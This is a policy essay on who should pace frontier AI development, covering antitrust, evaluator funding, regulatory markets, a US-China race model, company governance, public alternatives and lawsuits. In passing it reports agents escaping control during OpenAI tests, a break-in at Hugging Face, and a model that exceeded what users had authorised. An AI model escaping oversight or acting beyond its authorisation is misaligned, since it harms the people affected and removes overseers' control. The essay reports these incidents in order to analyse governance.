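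A court may soon have to decide when AI companies can legally coordinate a slowdown. On 18 September four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, on behalf of other subscribers. They argue that a coordinated slowdown would give customers less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Their evidence includes Amodei's September essay and the support that Altman, Musk and Hassabis expressed on the same day. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, but their complaint says competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous" (quoted in CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*).

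The suit may well fail, because publicly agreeing with an essay is very different from agreeing on a pace. It could still make executives more careful about what they say to each other, including about safety.

Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, replied that when companies ask for regulations and an antitrust exemption together, "all of my alarm bells go off", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, also objected to a few large companies writing rules behind a waiver. Even OpenAI's chief lobbyist said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for weeks and didn't need a waiver to talk about it. But the requests may have gone beyond conversations, since Law360's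 *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

Most of the experts who answered the Chamber of Commerce opposed an exemption but thought that official guidance would help. For example, the Justice Department can issue a business review letter telling companies in advance whether the department would challenge their plan. The head of its antitrust division has offered to meet with any frontier company. Some guidance is overdue, since the government withdrew its general guidelines for cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026, as *The "Safety" Cartel* points out. A business review letter wouldn't stop subscribers from suing, but a court might find it persuasive.

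A law that set the pace of AI development would mostly avoid the antitrust problem, because companies that obeyed it would not be making a deal with each other. Sacks opposes both an antitrust waiver and a government approval process. That leaves companies to slow down separately and voluntarily, which is the hardest kind of slowdown to sustain when they are racing each other.

### Who pays the evaluators?

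Pacing depends on evaluators everyone trusts, but Sacks says METR is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". The American Conservative reports that METR takes no money from AI companies but gets part of its funding from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It also reports that one of Open Philanthropy's founders, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario Amodei's sister.

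These ties are a fair reason for concern. METR did report how fast Anthropic's models were improving, which hardly helped the company, but a single investigation can't prove independence, especially when the company redacted part of the report.

Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, for $1 billion over five years. This creates a more ordinary conflict of interest, because a firm earning $200 million a year from a client has a reason to keep that client happy. Gabriela Ramos asks in *What Amodei's call for an AI pause gets wrong* how companies would select their evaluators, but companies probably shouldn't be the ones to select them.

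A public agency could assign the evaluators and pay them from a charge on all frontier companies. A charge of 0.1% on Anthropic's and OpenAI's current revenue would raise about $108 million a year, more than ten times the reported budget of CAISI, the government's testing office. The evaluators could still have conflicts of interest, for instance if they hope to work for an AI company later, but a company couldn't replace them for being strict.

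### Rules that arrive too late

Governments have often been as late to regulate other technologies as they were with leaded petrol. Michael Hiltzik gives examples in *Of course the government should regulate AI* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). A court effectively ended hydraulic gold mining in California in 1884, after miners had devastated parts of the Sacramento Valley. Doctors identified black lung disease in coal miners in the mid-nineteenth century, but the federal government didn't regulate the dust that causes it until 1969.

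Hiltzik thinks AI companies welcome regulation as long as they design it, and he quotes Altman's view that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for the benefits. He doesn't conclude that governments should leave AI alone. His warning is reasonable but hard for regulators to act on, because the people who best understand frontier models mostly work for the companies that make them, and a detailed rule may be out of date by the time it takes effect.

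*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes a way to get technical expertise without letting the industry decide what is acceptable. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark works at Anthropic. They argue that ordinary regulation has a technical deficit, because officials can't translate their aims into technical requirements quickly enough, and that industry standards have a democratic deficit, because private companies end up making value choices that belong to the public.

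In a *regulatory market*, the government sets the outcome it wants, such as a low rate of accidents in self-driving cars. To get a licence as a regulator, a private firm must show that it can achieve that outcome. Each AI company must buy the services of a licensed regulator, which may write rules, monitor the company and penalise violations. The government audits the private regulators and makes sure they compete. A private regulator for banks, for example, might build software that samples each bank's transactions and checks how its AI systems perform.

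Hadfield and Clark expect competition to produce better methods of regulation, which they think the public sector is unlikely to invent. A private regulator could also work in many countries by getting a licence in each and adjusting its service to local requirements. Some of the necessary skills already exist. Fortune (2026) names METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and the large audit firms, and argues that the missing part is a system that requires companies to use them.

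The method should work well when outcomes are frequent and easy to count. Suppose one regulator's banks let through one fraud in every 1,000 payments, and another's let through one in 2,000. After a million payments each, the first group has 1,000 frauds and the second has 500, so the government can easily tell which regulator is better.

Catastrophes are so rare that a government would learn very little from regulators' safety records until it was too late. Suppose a good regulator holds the risk of an AI catastrophe to 0.1% a year and a bad one allows 1%. After ten years, the good regulator has a 99% chance of a clean record, but the bad one still has a 90% chance.

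Competition between private regulators could then do harm. If one regulator tests each model for six weeks and another for two, AI companies will prefer the quicker one unless the government can show that the shorter tests are worse. With only about five frontier developers, a private regulator might also depend on one client for half its income. Hadfield and Clark say that regulatory markets won't suit every case, and catastrophic risk from frontier models may be one of the cases they suit least.

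The government could improve oversight by judging regulators on things that happen more often. It could hire hackers to attack the companies each regulator supervises, or plant known faults in a model and count how many the regulator finds. It could also assign regulators to companies. But officials would need considerable technical skill to do this well, and the proposal exists partly because they lack it.

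### Letting the industry inspect itself

Several companies prefer an industry-run body under government supervision. Google's president of global affairs, Walker (2026), proposed in June that an industry-backed organisation set safety standards for frontier models and verify voluntary audits, with federal oversight. In July Hassabis published a similar plan modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026). Lawfare also favours this kind of body because it can address the collective-action problem that no company can solve alone.

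Nuclear power is an encouraging example of self-regulation. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear companies created an institute through which their experts inspect each other's plants. A member of its advisory board argues in the Los Angeles Times article *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026) that the institute has made reactors safer and more profitable, largely because the industry supplied the best experts. But self-regulation also needs a government that can credibly step in if it fails, and the board member fears that the United States no longer has one. That fear seems too pessimistic, since the government blocked new models from Anthropic and OpenAI earlier in 2026.

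The nuclear institute also never replaced the public regulator, which licenses reactors and can shut them down. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, makes the general case for such public authority. In September, Wheeler called for oversight that would make AI companies' decisions serve the public interest (*Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, 2026). Elsewhere he writes that "Power does not regulate itself" and that democratic institutions, rather than the companies that control AI, should write the rules for it.

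Wheeler is open to the industry's help. In a July article for Brookings, he called Hassabis's proposal self-serving but thought that, with government involvement, common standards could also cover AI's wider effects on the public. But in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) objects that the accord six companies signed at the White House in September leaves them free to define the scope of their own oversight.

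Lina Khan, who ran the FTC under President Biden, offers some evidence for this distrust in *Slippery slop*. She recalls that Meta began setting up its own oversight measures around 2018, and that jury trials later revealed it had concealed evidence of serious harm to children and teenagers. Khan wants mandatory testing, independent supervision and the break-up of the largest AI companies, and thinks prosecutors can use existing laws against them. City Journal argues instead that self-regulation offers the best prospect for sensible measures.

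Meta's case and the nuclear industry's suggest that companies inspect each other seriously when one firm's accident would hurt them all and a public regulator can punish them. A serious AI accident would probably hurt the whole industry, so the main thing missing is the public regulator. Companies' experts could help the regulator find problems, but the regulator should decide how much risk is acceptable and what happens to a company that exceeds that limit.

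### Racing another country

American regulators have no authority over Chinese companies. People often describe the race between the two countries as a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. If that is right, an agreement to slow down will collapse unless someone enforces it.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, show that it may not be right. In their model, two countries each choose either a careful pace or a faster one that neglects safety. One of them will develop AGI first, which is worth more than being second. If either country accelerates, both face the extra danger.

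Suppose coming first is worth 100 points and coming second is worth 40. Two countries that choose the same pace are equally likely to come first, but a country that accelerates alone has an 80% chance. The table gives a country's average score for two estimates of the danger.

| What the country does | Danger costs 10 points | Danger costs 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Is careful, and so is its rival | 70 | 70 |
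| Accelerates while its rival is careful | 78 | 58 |
| Is careful while its rival accelerates | 42 | 22 |
| Accelerates, and so does its rival | 60 | 40 |

If the danger subtracts 10 points, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating, so they end up with 60 points instead of 70. If the danger subtracts 30, they are in a *coordination game*, where a country should accelerate only if it expects its rival to. If each expects the other to be careful, neither gains by breaking the agreement.

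The dividing line is (0.5 − x)(A − B), where A is the value of being first, B the value of being second, and x the chance that a careful country beats an accelerating one. In this example it is 0.3 × 60, or 18 points. Calling the race a prisoner's dilemma is therefore a claim about how large the danger is compared with the prize.

A disaster doesn't have to be very likely for a country to prefer that nobody builds the technology. Suppose a disaster would be four times as bad for the country as winning would be good, both compared with a world where nobody builds it. The country should then prefer that world once the chance of disaster is above 20%, even if it could build the technology unopposed. If a disaster would be 50 times as bad, the threshold is about 2%. The harm of losing to China doesn't affect this comparison, and matters only if the United States expects China to go ahead anyway.

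In every version of RAND's model, a country wants to accelerate if it believes its rival will, so the hard part is convincing each country that the other will hold back. RAND also assumes that both governments see the same danger. If China puts the harm at 10 points and the United States puts it at 30, China will accelerate, and the United States will do better by following. Persuading the other government that the danger is real may therefore achieve more than a treaty it signs without believing in the danger.

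Countries can sometimes escape a real prisoner's dilemma too, because each can respond when the other cheats. In the case where the danger subtracts 10 points, suppose each country threatens to accelerate permanently if it catches the other accelerating. A country that keeps the agreement scores 70. A country that cheats scores 78 if AGI arrives before its rival notices, and 60 if the rival notices first. Ignoring what the countries score in the meantime, cheating gives a higher expected score only if the chance that AGI arrives first is above about 56%. Inspectors who detect cheating quickly make an agreement much more stable, but recursive self-improvement makes it less stable, because a head start of a few months could then decide the race.

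RAND's assumption that the danger is the same whether one country accelerates or both do may also make racing look better than it is. If the danger subtracted 30 points when one country accelerated and 50 when both did, a country whose rival was accelerating would score 22 by holding back and 20 by accelerating too, so it would do better to hold back even without an agreement.

### Slowing down with a lead

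The United States might also slow down without China if its companies were far enough ahead. The AI Futures Project estimates that the proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would set them back perhaps three and a half to five months. They would still be ahead if they started with a nine-month lead, but might not be if they started with only four. Sacks notes that Anthropic and OpenAI say their lead is growing because of recursive self-improvement. If so, the United States can delay longer than it could before without falling behind.

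Slowing the leading developers may also slow those behind them. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other Chinese developers of copying Claude, and they can't copy a model that hasn't been built. A slowdown would therefore limit how quickly they could catch up, though it wouldn't help once they were close enough to make their own discoveries.

An American slowdown can make people safer even if China doesn't slow down. Suppose American companies add 1 percentage point a year to the risk of a global disaster and Chinese companies add 0.4. A US rule halves the American share, but Chinese companies speed up and add another 0.2 points. The total still falls from 1.4 to 1.1 points a year. The rule would backfire if the Chinese increase were more than 0.5 points, or if China winning the AI race would itself be a disaster for other reasons.

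Critics of pacing disagree about what to fear from China. Sacks treats it as a rival that probably won't cooperate. The American Conservative values China's cheap open-weight models as competition for Anthropic and OpenAI, and worries that an agreement with Beijing would remove that competition. Hugging Face used one of those models, GLM, to analyse the July attack because safeguards in Anthropic's models blocked the work. Both concerns can be valid, but a policy that protects the American lead by keeping Chinese models out would also protect the American incumbents.

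### Washington and Beijing

The US government has responded to the call for pacing mostly by leaving it to the companies. Trump rejected a slowdown in September and later that month promised "tremendous self-regulation" after lunch with AI executives at the White House.

International coordination is the last and most distant of the three steps in Amodei's September essay, and he accepts that it would need inspections and verified compliance. Sacks thinks China is very unlikely to join a global agreement. Xi Jinping has spoken publicly about the risk of losing control of AI, which at least suggests that Beijing and Washington could discuss that danger, but neither government has committed to slowing down. In RAND's coordination game, two governments that both prefer a careful pace can still race because neither has given the other a reason to expect restraint.

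## What could replace commercial development?

Some people doubt that any rule can make a company careful enough while it still has to please investors and beat its rivals. They would rather change whom the company answers to, give the work to a public body, or forbid the work altogether. Each alternative removes only some of the pressure to rush.

### OpenAI's changes of form

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, with no shareholders to pay. Donations couldn't cover the cost of the computing power it wanted, so in 2019 it set up a company, controlled by the nonprofit, that could take investors' money but limited what they could earn. The first investors could receive up to 100 times their stake, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit.

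A low enough limit on profits could prevent a reckless launch. In the earlier example, two companies could each spend $10 billion to launch a dangerous system, with a 50% chance of making $100 billion. If a cap limited that return to less than $20 billion, launching would lose money on average, so neither company would launch. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) models a related idea, in which companies promise beforehand to share enormous profits. A company then loses less by coming second, so it has less reason to cut safety to come first.

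OpenAI's cap was much too high to work this way. And any profit above it would have gone to the nonprofit that controlled the company, so the people in charge could still want all of the profit, even if only to give it away.

In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff, many of whom had stakes in the company, threatened to leave, and within five days Altman was back with a mostly new board. The old board had the legal power to remove its chief executive, but without the staff it would have had little left to control. In Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, a man who sued OpenAI to keep its products out of Hawaii complains that the new board removed safety oversight and that OpenAI backed away from a promise to devote 20% of its computing power to safety research.

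In October 2025 OpenAI became a *public benefit corporation* and dropped the profit cap. Such a corporation seeks profit like any other, but its directors must balance investors' interests against those of the people it affects and the public purpose in its charter, as CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* explains. On safety and security, however, OpenAI's charter requires directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests. A foundation, the successor to the nonprofit, still appoints the directors.

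That is a strong duty, but hardly anyone can enforce it. Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are registered, doesn't require an independent audit of whether a company pursues its public purpose. Shareholders can sue to enforce the duty if they hold 2% of the stock or $2 million worth, but people a model might harm can't. Hugging Face, for example, could sue OpenAI over the break-in, but not for neglecting its mission.

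The break-in happened about nine months after the new charter took effect. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from models during testing and missed signs over several weeks that agents had escaped. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. No court has ruled on the allegations. If they are true, the board's duty to put safety first had little effect on how the company ran its tests.

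### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and five trustees with no financial stake in the company have the power to choose directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes this power as a way to keep the company to its mission.

The trust formally elects a majority of the board, but in a serious dispute with the founders it can count on only three of the seven seats. According to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the trustees choose three directors directly, and other shareholders, among whom the founders hold most of the votes, choose another three. The trustees nominate the seventh, who might break a tie, but they can't appoint or remove that director without the consent of a committee that the founders will probably control. The trustees also can't dismiss Amodei themselves or overrule everyday decisions.

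Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus, that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance and not for AI safety. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*

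The arrangement removes one kind of commercial pressure. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives the example of Twitter, whose directors had to accept Musk's very high offer in 2022 even if they thought he was the wrong owner. Anthropic's directors could refuse such an offer. But the company still needs customers and has rivals. The trust and the founders' votes mostly protect the founders' judgement from investors, and do much less to protect the public if the founders are wrong.

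### What the mission has cost

In September, OpenAI made the expensive decision to cancel the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. The model did not reliably stay within what users had authorised, according to AFP's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026). OpenAI had paused training a week earlier, according to Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). OpenAI gave safety as the reason for both decisions, but didn't say that its foundation or charter had required either. An ordinary company might also cancel a product that exceeds its instructions. OpenAI also had another reason to be careful, because Florida had asked a judge that month to stop it developing new models without outside oversight.

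Anthropic gave up Pentagon business and delayed a training run. It also warns investors that its mission may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* Its legal form protected the executives who made these choices from shareholders who might have preferred the revenue, but it allows such sacrifices without requiring them. There is no public case of Anthropic's trustees or OpenAI's foundation forcing executives to give up revenue they wanted to keep.

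Russell reports in *OpenAI asks AG to investigate Elon Musk's 'anti-competitive' behavior ahead of trial* that OpenAI has announced gifts of $1 billion a year for Alzheimer's research, child safety and other causes. Anthropic has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. These gifts cost shareholders money, but they don't make a model safer, and they grow with the company's success.

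The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) points out that Anthropic's prospectus uses the term "Company Purpose" 42 times but offers no assurance that the company will achieve it. Mowshowitz reads the document as downplaying how much Anthropic would give up for safety. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell, thinks the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. Anthropic could afford such a test, since it had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, before its record share sale.

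### Buying the companies

A government could remove the shareholders altogether by nationalising AI companies. Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders propose that the United States do this with OpenAI and Anthropic if the markets reject them. At a value of $2 trillion, Anthropic alone would cost almost $6,000 per American, though it would be much cheaper after a crash.

The government would then have to cover the two companies' costs. At their third-quarter rate, they spend about $154 billion a year and take in $108 billion. Taxpayers would have to cover the $46 billion difference if the government kept selling the models, and the full $154 billion if it stopped. If the government relied on sales, it would also keep some of the commercial incentive that public ownership was supposed to remove.

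Nationalisation could end the race between the two companies, because the government could merge them. But the government would then have to inspect itself. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress decided in 1974 to break it up, partly because the two roles conflicted. A public AI developer would need a separate regulator with the power to stop it.

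### A laboratory like CERN

Another proposal is a laboratory that many countries own together, modelled on CERN, the particle physics centre near Geneva. CERN's member states pay according to their national income, and each has a vote on its council. A similar AI laboratory would have no investors to satisfy, and its members would have less reason to race each other if they shared what it built.

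An international project to replace commercial development would need far more money than CERN, which costs about $1.5 billion a year. Anthropic spends that much in roughly eight days. Twenty countries could match Anthropic's current spending if each paid $3.5 billion a year. Rich countries could afford that, but it is a lot to commit to a project they don't control.

CERN's founding agreement also rules out military work and requires CERN to publish its results. These rules suit particle physics better than AI, because a joint AI laboratory would have to keep dangerous models secret and its members would have to agree on who could use them and for what. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from Perry World House, argues that traditional arms control is a poor fit for AGI and suggests an "AI cartel" that would separate military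 from civilian uses. The separation would be hard to maintain, since a model that helps engineers find and fix flaws in a hospital's software can also help an attacker find the same flaws.

A joint laboratory also wouldn't end the race by itself. Companies would keep racing unless the members stopped them, and a laboratory without the United States or China would leave out at least one of the main competitors.

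### A careful public competitor

A government could instead compete with the companies. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues consider a public project that puts safety before speed, and find that cautious public entry "can improve welfare in some environments". According to UChicago Harris, such a project could offer a safer route to AGI and make private competitors more careful. Switzerland is already pursuing a similar approach.

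The example of the two launchers shows one way a public competitor could make companies more careful. The company was willing to launch at an expected loss of $35 billion because it expected to lose $75 billion if it waited and an equally dangerous rival launched. If the rival were instead a public laboratory whose system had only a 10% chance of causing the $150 billion loss, the company would expect to lose $15 billion by waiting, so it would wait. The same would be true as long as the public system's chance of failure was below about 23%.

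But an extra competitor can make a race more dangerous, especially if it takes chips and researchers that companies would otherwise have used. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% if a company finishes first and 5% if the public laboratory does, and the laboratory has a one in five chance of winning. If the companies behave as before, the overall risk falls from 20% to 17%. If they rush to beat the laboratory and their own risk rises above about 24%, the overall risk is higher than it would be without the laboratory.

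A public laboratory therefore has to be good enough to beat the companies sometimes, which would probably cost tens of billions of dollars a year. Companies also have to believe that it will stay careful. If a president demands results before an election, the laboratory will start racing as the companies do.

### Generals instead of shareholders

A state developer may be under more dangerous pressure than a company. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if they thought falling behind a rival was unacceptable. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams take the most risk when they consider a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. That attitude describes hostile governments better than it describes Google and Anthropic, especially as Google owns shares in Anthropic.

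A race between states would also encourage secrecy, so outsiders would be less likely to notice mistakes. Companies keep secrets too, but Hugging Face could report OpenAI's break-in to the FBI, and California could take OpenAI to court. Victims of a secret government project might never learn who attacked them, and American law limits when people can sue the federal government.

A separate danger is that a government with sole control of very capable AI could use it to watch its opponents and to replace officials and soldiers who might refuse an unlawful order. Anthropic was able to refuse some military uses of its models, but nobody would have been in a position to refuse if the government had owned the company. An international laboratory would divide this control among its members, though it would make decisions more slowly.

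*Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that racing makes opponents more likely to race, and that people may overestimate the benefits of winning. If the United States nationalised its leading developers, China might reasonably see this as a weapons programme. A public laboratory could reassure China by letting foreign inspectors in, but a military laboratory is unlikely to admit them. The risk of provoking a race is a strong argument against a secret national project, but a much weaker one against public ownership in general.

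### Forbidding the next step

Prohibition, as in the bill from Bernie Sanders and Casar, would stop both companies and governments. In December 2025 Sanders also called for a moratorium on new data centres, which would slow AI by limiting its supply of computing power.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, and that countries should therefore enforce a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which describes their position, warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

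A ban needs inspectors but no money for development. It removes the commercial reward for developers who obey but increases it for any who cheat, because a secret developer would have no competitors. A ban therefore depends on detection even more than a slowdown does.

Many Americans might support measures to slow AI development. In a February 2026 Pew poll, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly, according to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. But people who want slower progress may not want a ban.

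### Asking a court for a freeze

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that the companies "must be stopped" because they have no realistic plan to prevent the harm their technology causes.

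The case rests on California's unfair competition law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. California also forbids a *public nuisance*, meaning something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The nonprofits argue that developing AI the companies can't control is a public nuisance because it endangers public health and interferes with property such as computer systems. A business practice that creates a nuisance is unlawful, so the nonprofits can ask a judge to stop it under the unfair competition law.

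A private plaintiff under that law must have lost money or property. This explains why the nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. They are asking the court to bar the development or deployment of new models. Existing products could stay on sale, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) reports that the founder of Irreplaceable Education Fund wants the freeze to last until the technology is under control and Americans have a say in its future.

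Other plaintiffs have asked for narrower orders. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* describes the cases from Florida and a group of eight states.

| Who is suing | Companies | Main order sought |
|---|---|---|
| Four nonprofits | Five frontier developers | No new models |
| Florida | OpenAI | No new models without outside oversight |
| Eight states | OpenAI | No self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that they share human values, plus penalties |
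| California | OpenAI | Injunctions, repayment of profits from misconduct, and penalties |

The nonprofits rely heavily on what the companies' leaders have said. Amodei, for example, has put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at about 25%. That estimate covers what every developer and government might do, so it doesn't show that Anthropic's next model would be a nuisance. The break-ins are better legal evidence because they have already happened, but a judge could respond to them by ordering safer testing instead of a freeze.

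OpenAI argued in the Hawaii case that regulating AI is a political question for Congress and the president, and the companies could make the same argument here. A judge would also have to decide what counts as a new model and when the technology is under control. Even a complete victory would bind only five developers, and others could use the time to catch up.

### The case for keeping companies

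One argument for keeping development commercial is that investors fund it voluntarily and bear much of the loss if it fails. California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A public laboratory would have to compete with schools and hospitals for money every year.

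Companies also have a reason to spread the benefits, since they earn more when more people use their models. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have written that a future in which "power is broadly distributed" is safer. They compare AI with cars, which society made safer through better roads, seat belts and traffic laws without stopping people from driving. The comparison supports regulation as well as widespread use, because governments built most of the roads and wrote the traffic laws.

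Power is less concentrated with several companies and a separate regulator than it would be with a single state developer. But it is still concentrated when seven founders control most of the votes at one of the leading companies. Buying access to a model lets customers use it but gives them no control over what the company builds next.

The remaining argument is that the race would continue without companies. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, compares AI with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and finds AI harder to control, partly because its military and civilian uses are hard to separate and compliance is hard to verify. Dasdan also points to the war in Ukraine, where both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years despite international talks on such weapons. But countries at war are an extreme case, and their behavior is weak evidence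 about a joint laboratory set up by countries in peacetime.

### Who should set the pace?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the companies decide. Karpf thinks Amodei is sincerely concerned but puts his commercial ambitions first, since he is "not worried enough to delay going public". In Karpf's view, Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, and the company will revise any that get in its way.

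Karpf's best example is pay. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator who does similar work at the next desk for $80,000 could earn $320,000 more by moving to Anthropic, so they have good reason not to annoy the company. If the evaluator earns as much as Anthropic's staff, the money may come from people who have invested in Anthropic. Karpf compares the arrangement to that of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron.

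Karpf argues for regulation, writing that regulations shape market incentives and agreeing with Khan that the Federal Trade Commission could enforce the law more aggressively and hold companies liable for harm. Both remedies assume that companies will keep building AI.

Someone could still use Karpf's reasoning to argue for replacement. If companies can win over private evaluators with high salaries, they can also win over government inspectors, and the only lasting remedy might be to stop companies from doing frontier work. But a public laboratory would need the same researchers. As long as companies can offer the best of them tens of millions of dollars, the laboratory would have to match those offers or rely on people who care more about its mission than about money, as OpenAI did when it began.
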